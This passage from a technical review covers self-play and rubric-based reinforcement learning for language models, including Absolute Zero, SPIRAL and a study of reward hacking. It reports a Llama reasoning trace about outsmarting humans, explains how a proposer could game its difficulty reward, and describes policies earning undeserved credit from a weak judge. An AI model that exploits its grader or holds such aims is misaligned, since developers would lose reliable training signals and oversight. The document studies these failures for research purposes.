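| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then ordinary instruction examples | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

The third row is the most useful comparison, because those models had everything except the self-play. They achieved about 60% of the total gain. Self-play added roughly 1.4 points for LLaMA-2 and 1 point for Baichuan-2, a real but small effect. The choice of game mattered too. When LLaMA-2 trained by self-play on two non-adversarial word games, Twenty Questions and a city-guessing game, its average score fell below its starting point.

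### From poker to mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the imitation stage and trained models on noughts and crosses, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker (a form of poker with a three-card deck). One policy played both sides. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

One difficulty is that the two sides of a game may not have equal chances. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, so its average reward is +0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A win then says less about the quality of the first player's moves than about the second's. Liu and colleagues kept a running average for each side of each game and subtracted it from the reward:

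advantage = reward − average reward for that side of that game

In the example, a win is worth 0.8 to the first player and 1.2 to the second. Without this correction, the policy's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

The main results are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

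| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models and gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two had already had further training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Kuhn poker alone accounted for 9.4 of Qwen3-4B-Base's 10.5 points. A three-card game can't teach much mathematics, so self-play probably brought out ways of working that the base model already had and that ordinary further training also brings out.

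Liu and colleagues tried to identify these habits by having GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. One habit was working through the possible cases in turn. For example, a poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet will lose two chips by calling but only one by folding, so folding is better. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Another habit, calculating the average outcome of a choice, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with a habit carrying over from games to mathematics, but they don't establish that the games caused it to appear there.

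The comparison with other opponents is better evidence for self-play itself. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed, although the rewards varied, so the gains can't come from just any varied reward. Training against a fixed language model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first and then levelled off. The win rates suggest why:

| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, when training against Gemini | Win rate against a recent copy, in self-play |
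|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

When trained against Gemini, the policy lost every game at step 16, so it had no successes to learn from. By the end it was winning most of them, and Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit Gemini's particular weaknesses. In self-play, the games stayed even throughout.

### How Absolute Zero sets its own problems

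In task-setting self-play, the model has to produce both problems and reliable answers to them, which is harder than producing an opponent. Zhao and colleagues solved this with Python. Every problem concerns a program, an input and the resulting output. The software hides one of these, and the solver has to supply it.

As an invented example, take a program that adds up the digits of a whole number. For the input 407, its output is 11.

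| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The program and 407 | 11 | Compares it with the program's real output |
| Find an input | The program and 11 | Any input that gives 11, such as 407 or 29 | Runs the program on that input |
| Write the program | 407 → 11, 52 → 7 and a short description | A program that adds up digits | Runs it on other pairs too, such as 68 → 14 |

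For the first two tasks, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output, so the proposer doesn't have to work out the answer to its own problem. For the third, the proposer takes a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a description. The solver is given only half of the input-output pairs, so it can't pass by listing the answers it was shown.

Python also filters the problems. Each program must run without an error, return something, and avoid certain packages that could damage the system. It must also give the same output each time, because otherwise the checker could not mark an answer. The software tests this by running the program twice, which catches most programs that behave randomly but could miss one whose output rarely changes.

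The first example in the system's memory was a program that returns its input. The model wrote all the later examples. Each time, it was given some of its own earlier problems and told to write something different.

### Rewarding a problem for its difficulty

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (In practice, a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.5 and a badly formatted one gets −1.) The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

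proposer's reward = 1 − s, if some attempts succeed and some fail

proposer's reward = 0, if all succeed or all fail

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the proposer gets a reward of 0.75. It gets 0.875 for one success and 0.125 for seven. The reward is zero if every attempt fails, because the problem may be impossible, and also if every attempt succeeds, because there is nothing to learn from it.

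The formula appears to favour the hardest problem that the solver can ever solve, but with a limited number of attempts it doesn't. Suppose the solver's chance of success on each attempt is p. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term removes the reward when all eight attempts fail. If p is 1%, the average reward is only 0.07, because most groups contain no success. The average reward peaks at about 0.65, when p is about 26%. This is close to the range where a model learns the most from rewards under GRPO, since the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is 0.44 at that success rate, compared with a maximum of 0.5.

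### What Absolute Zero achieved

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version specialised in code, and compared them with models of the same size trained on human-written problems. The scores below are averages over three programming tests and over six mathematics tests, and the last column is the mean of those two averages.

| Model | Human-written problems used in its reinforcement learning | Code | Maths | Average |
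|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

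The trained code model had the best overall average, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, and it narrowly led in programming. The last three models in the table did better in mathematics. Most of the rival models had trained on only one of the two subjects, which put them at a disadvantage in the overall average. Even so, the code model's 15-point rise in mathematics is striking because it had practised only on code.

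The size of these gains should be read with caution for two reasons. First, Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model averages 46.7, almost exactly what the base model reached through Absolute Zero, so self-play may have developed much the same abilities as ordinary further training. Second, Qwen models tend to improve even under random rewards, and Zhao and colleagues report no random-reward run to rule out that explanation. Outside the Qwen family, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose average rose from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 for a Llama model trained on human-written mathematics.

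Larger models gained more. The code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This suggests that the method might work even better with larger models, but three sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to measure their effect. The base model's average fell from 46.8 to 43.3 with only output-prediction tasks, to 43.8 without earlier problems as examples, and to 45.4 when they trained the solver but only prompted the proposer. Learning to set better problems therefore contributed 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Most of the gain came from varied problems with answers that Python could check.

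Zhao and colleagues also reported worrying reasoning from the Llama model. In one trace, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that self-improving systems still need human oversight. They saw several such traces but didn't measure how common they were or check whether the original Llama model also produced them, so it is unclear whether self-play caused them. A sentence in a reasoning trace also doesn't show that the model would act on it.

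### Breaking and repairing real software

Wei and colleagues addressed their own objection about the Python interpreter by having a model practise on real software. They started with existing projects and installed everything needed to run them. The model then played two roles, planting a bug in a project and trying to fix it.

To plant a bug, the model explores the project and finds out how to run its tests. It then changes the code so that some tests fail and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver receives the broken code and the missing tests, which show how the software should behave. It gets a reward of 1 if all the relevant tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise.

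Before the solver starts, automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. Enough tests must pass on the original code, and enough of those must fail on the broken version. The software also restores each changed file individually to see whether at least one failing test then passes. If none does, that file played no part in the bug, and the software rejects the whole problem.

Other precautions prevent cheating. The software restores the original test files before it marks a repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, where the solver could otherwise find the correct code. When a repair fails, the faulty result can become a new problem. This gives the solver bugs like those programmers create by accident, as well as bugs made by deleting code.

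The reward for planting a valid bug is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, unless all succeed or all fail, in which case it is −0.8. This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favours the same difficulty. The change leaves room for a lower reward of −1 when a bug fails the automatic checks.

The researchers used self-play to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. They also trained the same model on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected, and the self-play model scored higher on both collections throughout training. The collections describe bugs in ordinary English, which the self-play training never did, so the model's skill carried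 over to a different kind of request. Measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the consistency of the lead matters more than its size at any one moment.

A model that practised only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept producing new ones. When simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code, or to undo past improvements, produced better practice.

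Rewarding bugs for their difficulty had almost the same effect as rewarding any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the model to learn what makes a bug hard. Training the proposer in Absolute Zero also had only a small effect. In both cases, the supply of valid new problems seems to have mattered more than fine control over their difficulty.

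The training run used 512 H100 processors, 448 of them to produce rollouts. Supporters of self-play propose using computation like this in place of human-written problem descriptions. But many programmers had still written the projects and the existing tests that the model used to specify its bugs.

### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

In chess, a player can keep winning against a better opponent only by playing better. But Wei and colleagues point out that a proposer, which earns the most when the solver succeeds at a certain rate, can produce that rate without giving the solver anything useful to learn.

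The proposer could write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. The solver's success rate would then stay near the ideal whatever it wrote, and the proposer would receive its maximum average reward. Requiring the test to give the same result for the same code doesn't solve the problem, because the test can use the text of the solution to generate a number that is effectively random. The proposer could also hide a random failure in the program itself and make the code too confusing for the solver to find it.

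A subtler strategy works even if the checker blocks such tricks. If the solver often gets long multiplication wrong, the proposer can keep setting multiplication problems and make the numbers longer whenever the solver improves. The problems stay at the right difficulty, but the solver learns only long multiplication.

These are theoretical arguments about what a sufficiently capable proposer could do. Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on large, varied collections of real code and stopping self-play before the proposer moves far from its original instructions. On this account, self-play between a proposer and a solver is useful only in limited amounts, whereas AlphaZero's developers could let it play for as long as they liked.

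Wei and colleagues also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without continued exposure to human writing. Two copies of a model can communicate in a private code that people don't understand. Even in a game with simple rules, playing well against a copy differs from playing well with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive offer, but people often reject an unfair one.

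### Starting without human text

The language models described so far had all learned from human text before self-play began. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed that stage as well. It started with two small models whose parameters were random. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language. Each program, when run, outputs a sequence of bytes, the units in which computers store text, sound and images. The other model, the learner, practises predicting the next byte, much as in ordinary pre-training.

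The generator needs a reward for useful programs. Rewarding sequences that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are hard to predict and contain nothing to learn. The researchers instead compare two directions: the one in which a new sequence would push the learner's parameters, and the one in which they have been moving over roughly the second half of training so far. In simplified form,

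reward = |g · d|

where g is the gradient of the learner's prediction error on the new sequence, which gives the first direction, and d is the recent change in the parameters. (The full formula also rescales each parameter.) If the learner has already mastered a sequence, g is close to zero. Random bytes push the parameters in directions unrelated to their recent movement, so they earn little too. The reward is high for sequences that extend what the learner has recently been able to learn. The team chose this formula after trying several others on a small scale.

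They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its prediction error fell steadily as training used more computation, following the formula

L = E + A/C^α

where L is the error, C is the computation, and E is the level the error would approach with unlimited computation. A and α set how much the error can fall and how quickly. Ordinary pre-training follows the same kind of curve.

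The learner improved much more slowly when the researchers replaced self-play with programs drawn at random from the same language. Among 164 million random programs, they found none that produced the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), but the self-play generator had produced it by round 512. Self-play also worked better for images, music and speech than training on sequences from artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble the structure of language, though the grammars worked better for text and code.

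The experiment used very small models, which had fewer than 25 million parameters and could process only 4,096 bytes at once. The 7-billion-parameter models in the Absolute Zero experiments were at least 280 times larger. "Zero data" applies only to the training itself, because the researchers used prediction error on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

A more basic limit is that a learner can pick up general patterns such as repetition and nesting from programs, but not facts such as the capital of France or the side effects of a drug. Cowsik and colleagues accept that these facts must come from contact with the world. They present self-play as a possible addition to ordinary pre-training, especially when new human text becomes scarce or expensive, and not as a replacement.

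### What people still have to provide

Every success here relied on a rule or a program that settled the result. People also contributed more than the phrase "zero data" suggests:

| Method | What settles the result | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | The rules |
| Adversarial Taboo | A search for the secret word | The rules, a word list and instructions for ordinary practice |
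| SPIRAL | The rules of the games | Three games |
| Absolute Zero | Running the program in Python | Three kinds of task and one starting example |
| Software repair | The project's tests | The projects, their tests and advice on making bugs |
| Zero-data pre-training | Running the program to get the next byte | A programming language and a reward formula |

Self-play can therefore reduce the work of writing tasks where a suitable check already exists, and it can keep producing new tasks as the policy improves. But it doesn't create the check. A proposer could invent a thousand patients with different symptoms, and there would still be no program to grade the replies.

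## Do rubrics remove the shortage or pass it to their authors?

A judge could use rubrics to grade replies to a thousand invented patients, but someone would first have to write a rubric for each patient. Supporters point out that each rubric has to be written only once, and a judge can then apply it to as many rollouts as the training needs. Critics reply that rubrics only move the shortage from scores to people or models that can identify what a good answer contains.

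Reusing a rubric saves work. In training with *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 machine-written rubrics, the policy generated eight answers per prompt and went through the prompts up to five times, so one rubric could score up to 40 answers. But a reward model also turns a fixed amount of human work into unlimited scores, and it can score answers to new prompts, while a rubric written for one prompt is usually no help with another.

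The critics' case depends on where the knowledge behind a score comes from. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method from Amazon, contrasts two criteria for an answer about ice. The first requires the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, and a judge who knows no physics can apply it. The second requires a scientifically accurate explanation, so the judge must already know the explanation to apply it. In the paper's tests, judges agreed more often on criteria of the first kind, though the sample included only 59 of the second. Criteria that a judge can apply with little knowledge tend to require more knowledge from whoever writes them. For example, a model that would give the acidosis patient all 780 mEq of bicarbonate is unlikely to write a criterion recommending 150 mEq.

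### Experts as authors

HealthBench needed 262 doctors to write rubrics for 5,000 conversations. Barber and Denain give a range of $200 to $2,000 for a training task with its grader, which would put the cost of 5,000 rubrics at roughly $1 million to $10 million. The true figure could well be lower, since a checklist for a conversation needs no software environment. A large laboratory can afford this, but most university groups can't.

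Expertise does not guarantee a good rubric either. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system for generating rubrics, reviewed expert-written rubrics before choosing its test data and left out many datasets. Doctors agree only some of the time even when they apply the same criteria, and they have more room to differ when each writes a separate list. Gunjal and colleagues found that training a policy with physicians' rubrics worked no better than training it with machine-written rubrics based on reference answers.

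Experts could save time by writing general criteria that cover many prompts. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025) extracts such criteria from only 70 pairs of better and worse answers. With them, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the better answer, and the method beat fully trained reward models. But *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written rubrics were more accurate at identifying the better answer when they were specific to the question. General criteria may be enough for ordinary conversation, but they can't include the right dose of a particular drug.

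### Stronger models as authors

*RubricHub* replaces the experts with leading commercial models. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, first write criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. The software then merges their criteria. Finally, a model studies two of the best answers and adds harder criteria based on what makes them exceptional. The resulting rubrics for medical questions average more than 30 criteria.

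The team, led by researchers at the car maker Li Auto, trained Qwen3-14B with these rubrics and tested it on HealthBench:

| Model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B base model | 22.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 46.7 |
| Base model after imitating GPT-5.1's best answers | 44.4 |
| Base model after reinforcement learning with rubrics | 66.2 |
| Base model after both | 69.3 |
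| GPT-5 | 67.2 |

Ordinary further training accounts for about half of the 46.5-point rise from 22.8 to 69.3, since Qwen's own version gained 23.9 points. The remaining 22.6 points are the fairer measure of what the rubrics added.

Some of this must be distillation. Imitating GPT-5.1's answers added only 3.1 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone, but distillation can also happen less obviously, through the rubrics. If GPT-5.1 writes a criterion that a reply about chest tightness should mention pain spreading to the arm, the policy can learn this without ever imitating GPT-5.1's answers.

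Two of the team's other experiments suggest that this route matters. In one, they kept the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues' study but replaced the rubrics, which GPT-4o had written, and the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics had stronger authors but also came from a more elaborate process, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the authors' ability. In the other, they replaced their usual judge, a model with 120 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-7B, and the policy still reached 60.3. This judge is half the size of the policy, so it probably didn't supply the medical knowledge. The likely sources are the rubrics and the policy's own pre-training.

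Most of the gain came from rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from a simple prompt, which took the policy to 60.9. The later, more elaborate stages added only 5.3 points. There was no test of the same process with a rubric writer no better than Qwen3-14B, so the result shows that a leading model can replace the doctors, but not that the policy could have improved without either.

### The policy as its own author

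Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested whether a model can write useful rubrics for itself, which would prove the critics wrong. They trained Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B to judge which of two answers is better, and the original version of each model wrote the rubrics. They tested the judges on difficult pairs in which the worse answer is the more polished one. Most rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. For Tulu3, harmful changes clearly outnumbered helpful ones.

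An average near zero could mean that the judges ignored the rubrics or that good and bad rubrics cancelled out. To find out, the researchers sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them. They then compared the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had both a good rubric and a poor one:

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
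| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

The judges followed even poor rubrics, which made both judges less accurate than a coin toss. The gains from good rubrics are probably overstated, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one. The gains still show that an 8-billion-parameter model sometimes writes a useful rubric, though it can't reliably tell which of its rubrics are useful.

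Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, trains that missing skill. For each pair with a known preference, the model writes 16 rubrics, and the software measures how far each one moves the judge towards the right choice. The rubric writer learns from the most helpful and most misleading of these rubrics. The judge learns to recognise misleading rubrics and decides without them.

How well this worked depended on the model. Averaged over four tests, the Tulu3 judge scored 55.0 without rubrics, 52.8 with its own rubrics, 58.3 with C2 and 70.4 with rubrics from Qwen3-32B. Rubrics from the stronger model therefore helped Tulu3 far more than C2 training did. The Qwen3-8B judge scored 74.7 without rubrics and 78.5 with C2, about the same as the 78.4 it reached with Qwen3-32B's rubrics. A capable model may therefore not need a stronger one to write its rubrics. But its training still requires examples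 labeled with the right choice, and C2 took these from a dataset of 5,000 preferences.

### Training the author alongside the policy

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, removed the preference labels too. One Qwen3-8B model wrote both the answers and the rubrics, and training switched between the two jobs every 50 steps. A smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scored the answers and never changed. For its preferences, the main version paired a current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that the later answer was better. The reward for a rubric was

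0.7 × (score of later answer − score of earlier answer) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if the rubric is properly laid out and 0 if it isn't. If the judge gives the later answer 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5, a properly laid-out rubric earns 0.51.

Later answers aren't always better. If the policy starts to pad its answers, later ones will contain more padding, and the rubric writer will earn rewards for criteria that favour padding.

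Training made the rubrics more specific. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, including that the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area". The trained model put 80% of the weight on reaching the correct answer, 144. In effect, it wrote its own answer key, which a small judge can apply easily. But when the answer in such a rubric is wrong, the rubric rewards the mistake.

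Li and colleagues compared policies on twelve tests, of which only AlpacaEval measures open-ended writing. The programming test HumanEval+ has a large effect on the averages, so the table also gives the average without it.

| Author of the rubrics | All 12 tests | HumanEval+ | Other 11 tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.5 | 73.7 | 67.0 | 45.9 |
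| Qwen3-8B, trained first and then frozen | 68.3 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained alongside the policy | 69.3 | 86.2 | 67.7 | 42.2 |

The paper presents the 2.6-point lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics as evidence that a model can improve without outside supervision, but about nine-tenths of that lead comes from HumanEval+. The HumanEval+ advantage didn't carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 49.1 with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 40.5 with EvoLM's. On AlpacaEval, the kind of task for which developers most need rubrics, the trained model's rubrics did worse than those from GPT-4.1 and from its own untrained version.

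More surprisingly, the untrained 8-billion-parameter author roughly matched GPT-4.1. This could mean that a stronger author isn't needed, or that none of these rubrics taught the policy much. The main comparison doesn't show which, because it includes no score for the policy before training.

The researchers also checked whether rubrics written by EvoLM and GPT-4.1 ranked pairs of medical answers in the same order as the doctors' rubrics in HealthBench. EvoLM's rubrics did so for 58.4% of pairs and GPT-4.1's for 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%. EvoLM's improvement is real, but GPT-4.1's rubrics were little better than guessing. The small judge that applied the rubrics may explain some of the disagreement with the doctors, but a policy trained this way would still learn little of what the doctors wanted.

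A related result concerns the size of the judge. According to Stash's *Trend 2 — The bottleneck is the critic, not the generator*, a summary of workshop papers, *Self-Evolving Rubrics* found that a judge with 0.6 billion parameters produced a better policy than one with 14 billion, scoring 70.0 against 66.7. The suggested reason is that a weak judge can't solve the problem, so the rubric writer has to include the solution. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, apparently an earlier version of EvoLM, makes the more modest claim that a judge of this size gives a usable reward. EvoLM's own results show no clear pattern:

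| Judge's parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's average score | 67.9 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

These figures support using a cheap judge with detailed rubrics. They don't support the idea that a weaker judge is better.

### When the question limits the rubric

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a good author can't write a precise rubric for a vague question. Thousands of different answers might satisfy someone who asks for an explanation of machine learning. An author can list the contents of one answer, which penalises the others, or use criteria such as "clear and accurate", which leave the judge to decide how good an answer is.

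Narrowing the question carelessly creates a different problem. One user in their data asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model told only to make the question narrower rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline. The criteria required answers to give the exact figure and cite that guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO would have had no learning signal. Other rewrites referred to a complaint email the user had never supplied, and the rubric rewarded the policy for saying it couldn't see the email.

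QUBRIC rewrites the question and the rubric together. The original question in one example was "Explain how can I do machine learning trading", and the process goes as follows:

1. Four stronger models answer the question, and the software extracts the main points from their answers. Here these include allowing for transaction costs and avoiding look-ahead bias, which means letting a trading model learn from information that wouldn't have been available at the time.
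2. A model chooses one or two points that can form a definite answer. Here it chooses look-ahead bias.
3. It writes a situation that leads to this point without naming it. A trader's model is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading. The software processed all the historical data before dividing it into training and test sets. What went wrong, and how should the trader fix it?
4. Another prompt compares a stronger model's answer with the policy's and turns the differences into criteria. One is that the answer must identify look-ahead bias and explain how future information leaked into training.
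5. The software keeps the question only if the policy meets its criteria 20% to 50% of the time.

The researchers rewrote the testosterone question this way as a case about a powerlifter with an unusually high reading. Ten of the rewritten question's thirteen criteria distinguished between the policy's answers.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 such questions. On the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, its score rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. Rewriting the questions as situations without first extracting the main points gave 73.6. The model also improved by 6.3 points on average across tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that its training hadn't covered, though each of those results comes from a single run.

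These results support the claim about questions, but they also leave the author with more work, because writing a question now requires knowing the answer well enough to build a situation around it. In QUBRIC, four models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied this knowledge. The choice of judge mattered much less, since replacing a 235-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter one made no consistent difference. The researchers didn't repeat the process with a different set of models as authors because they found it too expensive, so even rubrics written entirely by machines have a noticeable cost.

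The rewritten questions also have more definite answers than the originals, so a policy may learn to diagnose the powerlifter without learning how to answer a vague question about what level is safe.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric also becomes less useful as the policy improves. Suppose two of eight early replies to the patient with chest tightness say when to call an ambulance. A criterion that rewards this advice scores those two above the other six. Once every reply includes the advice, the criterion no longer affects any advantage. Meanwhile, the policy may have started inventing statistics, which no criterion covers. People who claim that a rubric can be reused without limit overlook both problems.

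Several methods therefore revise the rubric during training. Online rubric elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares answers from the current policy with those from a reference model and writes criteria for the differences. DR Tulu, a 2025 project that trained a model to write long research reports, also updates its rubrics during training. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy itself is given eight of its answers and the existing criteria, and it generates criteria for qualities that the list misses. *EvoRubric* keeps at most ten of these additions per question. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a model to predict court judgments, revises its rubrics only at the end of each round, so that the standard doesn't change while the policy is learning from it. The revisions cover newly successful strategies and new kinds of failure.

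The gain from revision can be small. In EvoLM, continuing to train the rubric writer alongside the policy raised the score by one point compared with freezing it, and half of that point came from HumanEval+.

Self-written rubrics are more plausible if they can be revised during training. Writing a complete rubric in advance requires knowing everything that a good answer needs, while adding a criterion later only requires noticing that one of eight answers does something useful that the others don't. But if all eight omit the same warning sign, comparing them won't reveal the omission, and the author must already know that the sign matters.

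### An experiment that would settle it

The direct test is to train copies of one policy on the same medical questions and vary only who writes the rubrics. In one group, the policy writes its own. In another, a leading model writes them, and in a third, practising doctors do. A control group gets rubrics written for other questions, which would show how much of the gain comes from training of any kind.

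The policy must write its rubrics without seeing a stronger model's reference answer, and the judge must be no stronger than the policy. Otherwise, outside knowledge could enter the training. After training, doctors who didn't write any of the rubrics would compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

If the self-written rubrics achieved most of the improvement that the doctors' rubrics did, rubrics would have reduced the shortage of knowledgeable authors. If only rubrics written by the leading model or the doctors produced the gain, rubrics would mainly pass on what their authors know. That would still be useful, but the most capable models would have no stronger model to learn from and would depend on human experts.

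Existing studies each cover part of this design. Gunjal and colleagues had Qwen-7B write the rubrics for a policy of about the same size, but their judge was the stronger GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the test. EvoLM used a weak rubric author and a weak judge, but measured the policies with standard tests, most of which have checkable answers. The doctors' comparison is the expensive part, but it would take much less work than writing a training set because the doctors would only have to read a few hundred pairs of finished answers.

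## Does a higher rubric score mean a better answer?

Most studies of rubric training report a rubric score, usually given by a language model, and never ask doctors to compare the finished answers. That score can rise even when the answers don't improve. The judge may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or an answer may meet the criteria and still have faults the rubric doesn't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. Their employer, Scale AI, sells rubric-based training data, so it had little commercial reason to look for either problem.

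### Credit that the answer didn't earn

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, using rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit.

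To find out what the policy was learning, the team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They listed the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

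Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the criterion with weight 3, and only two reject the one with weight 2. The rate is then 3/10, or 30%. The measure probably understates the undeserved credit, because it counts a criterion only when all three panel models reject it.

| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
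|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The share of new credit that was undeserved showed no upward trend with the strong judge. With the weak judge, it reached about two-thirds by the end of the medical run. More capable policies didn't prevent the rise: when the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

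A rising rate alone doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. A judge that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria at one checkpoint and reject them at the next, and once real improvement slows, these random changes make up a larger share of the new credit. The panel's own scores are better evidence. By the panel's standard, training against the weak judge in the medical run improved the policy at first and then stopped helping. The panel's average score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

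The results on HealthBench were similar. The weak-judge policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but the scores they list give 19%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The weak-judge score rises and then falls, as Gao and colleagues found for reward models, but the fall is mild and the policy ended well above its starting point.

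The team compared the panel members and the other judges with pass/fail labels from medical and scientific experts, using F1 on a scale of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this test, the strong judge is about as accurate as the panel members that checked it. The panel members also agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they may share mistakes that an expert would not make.

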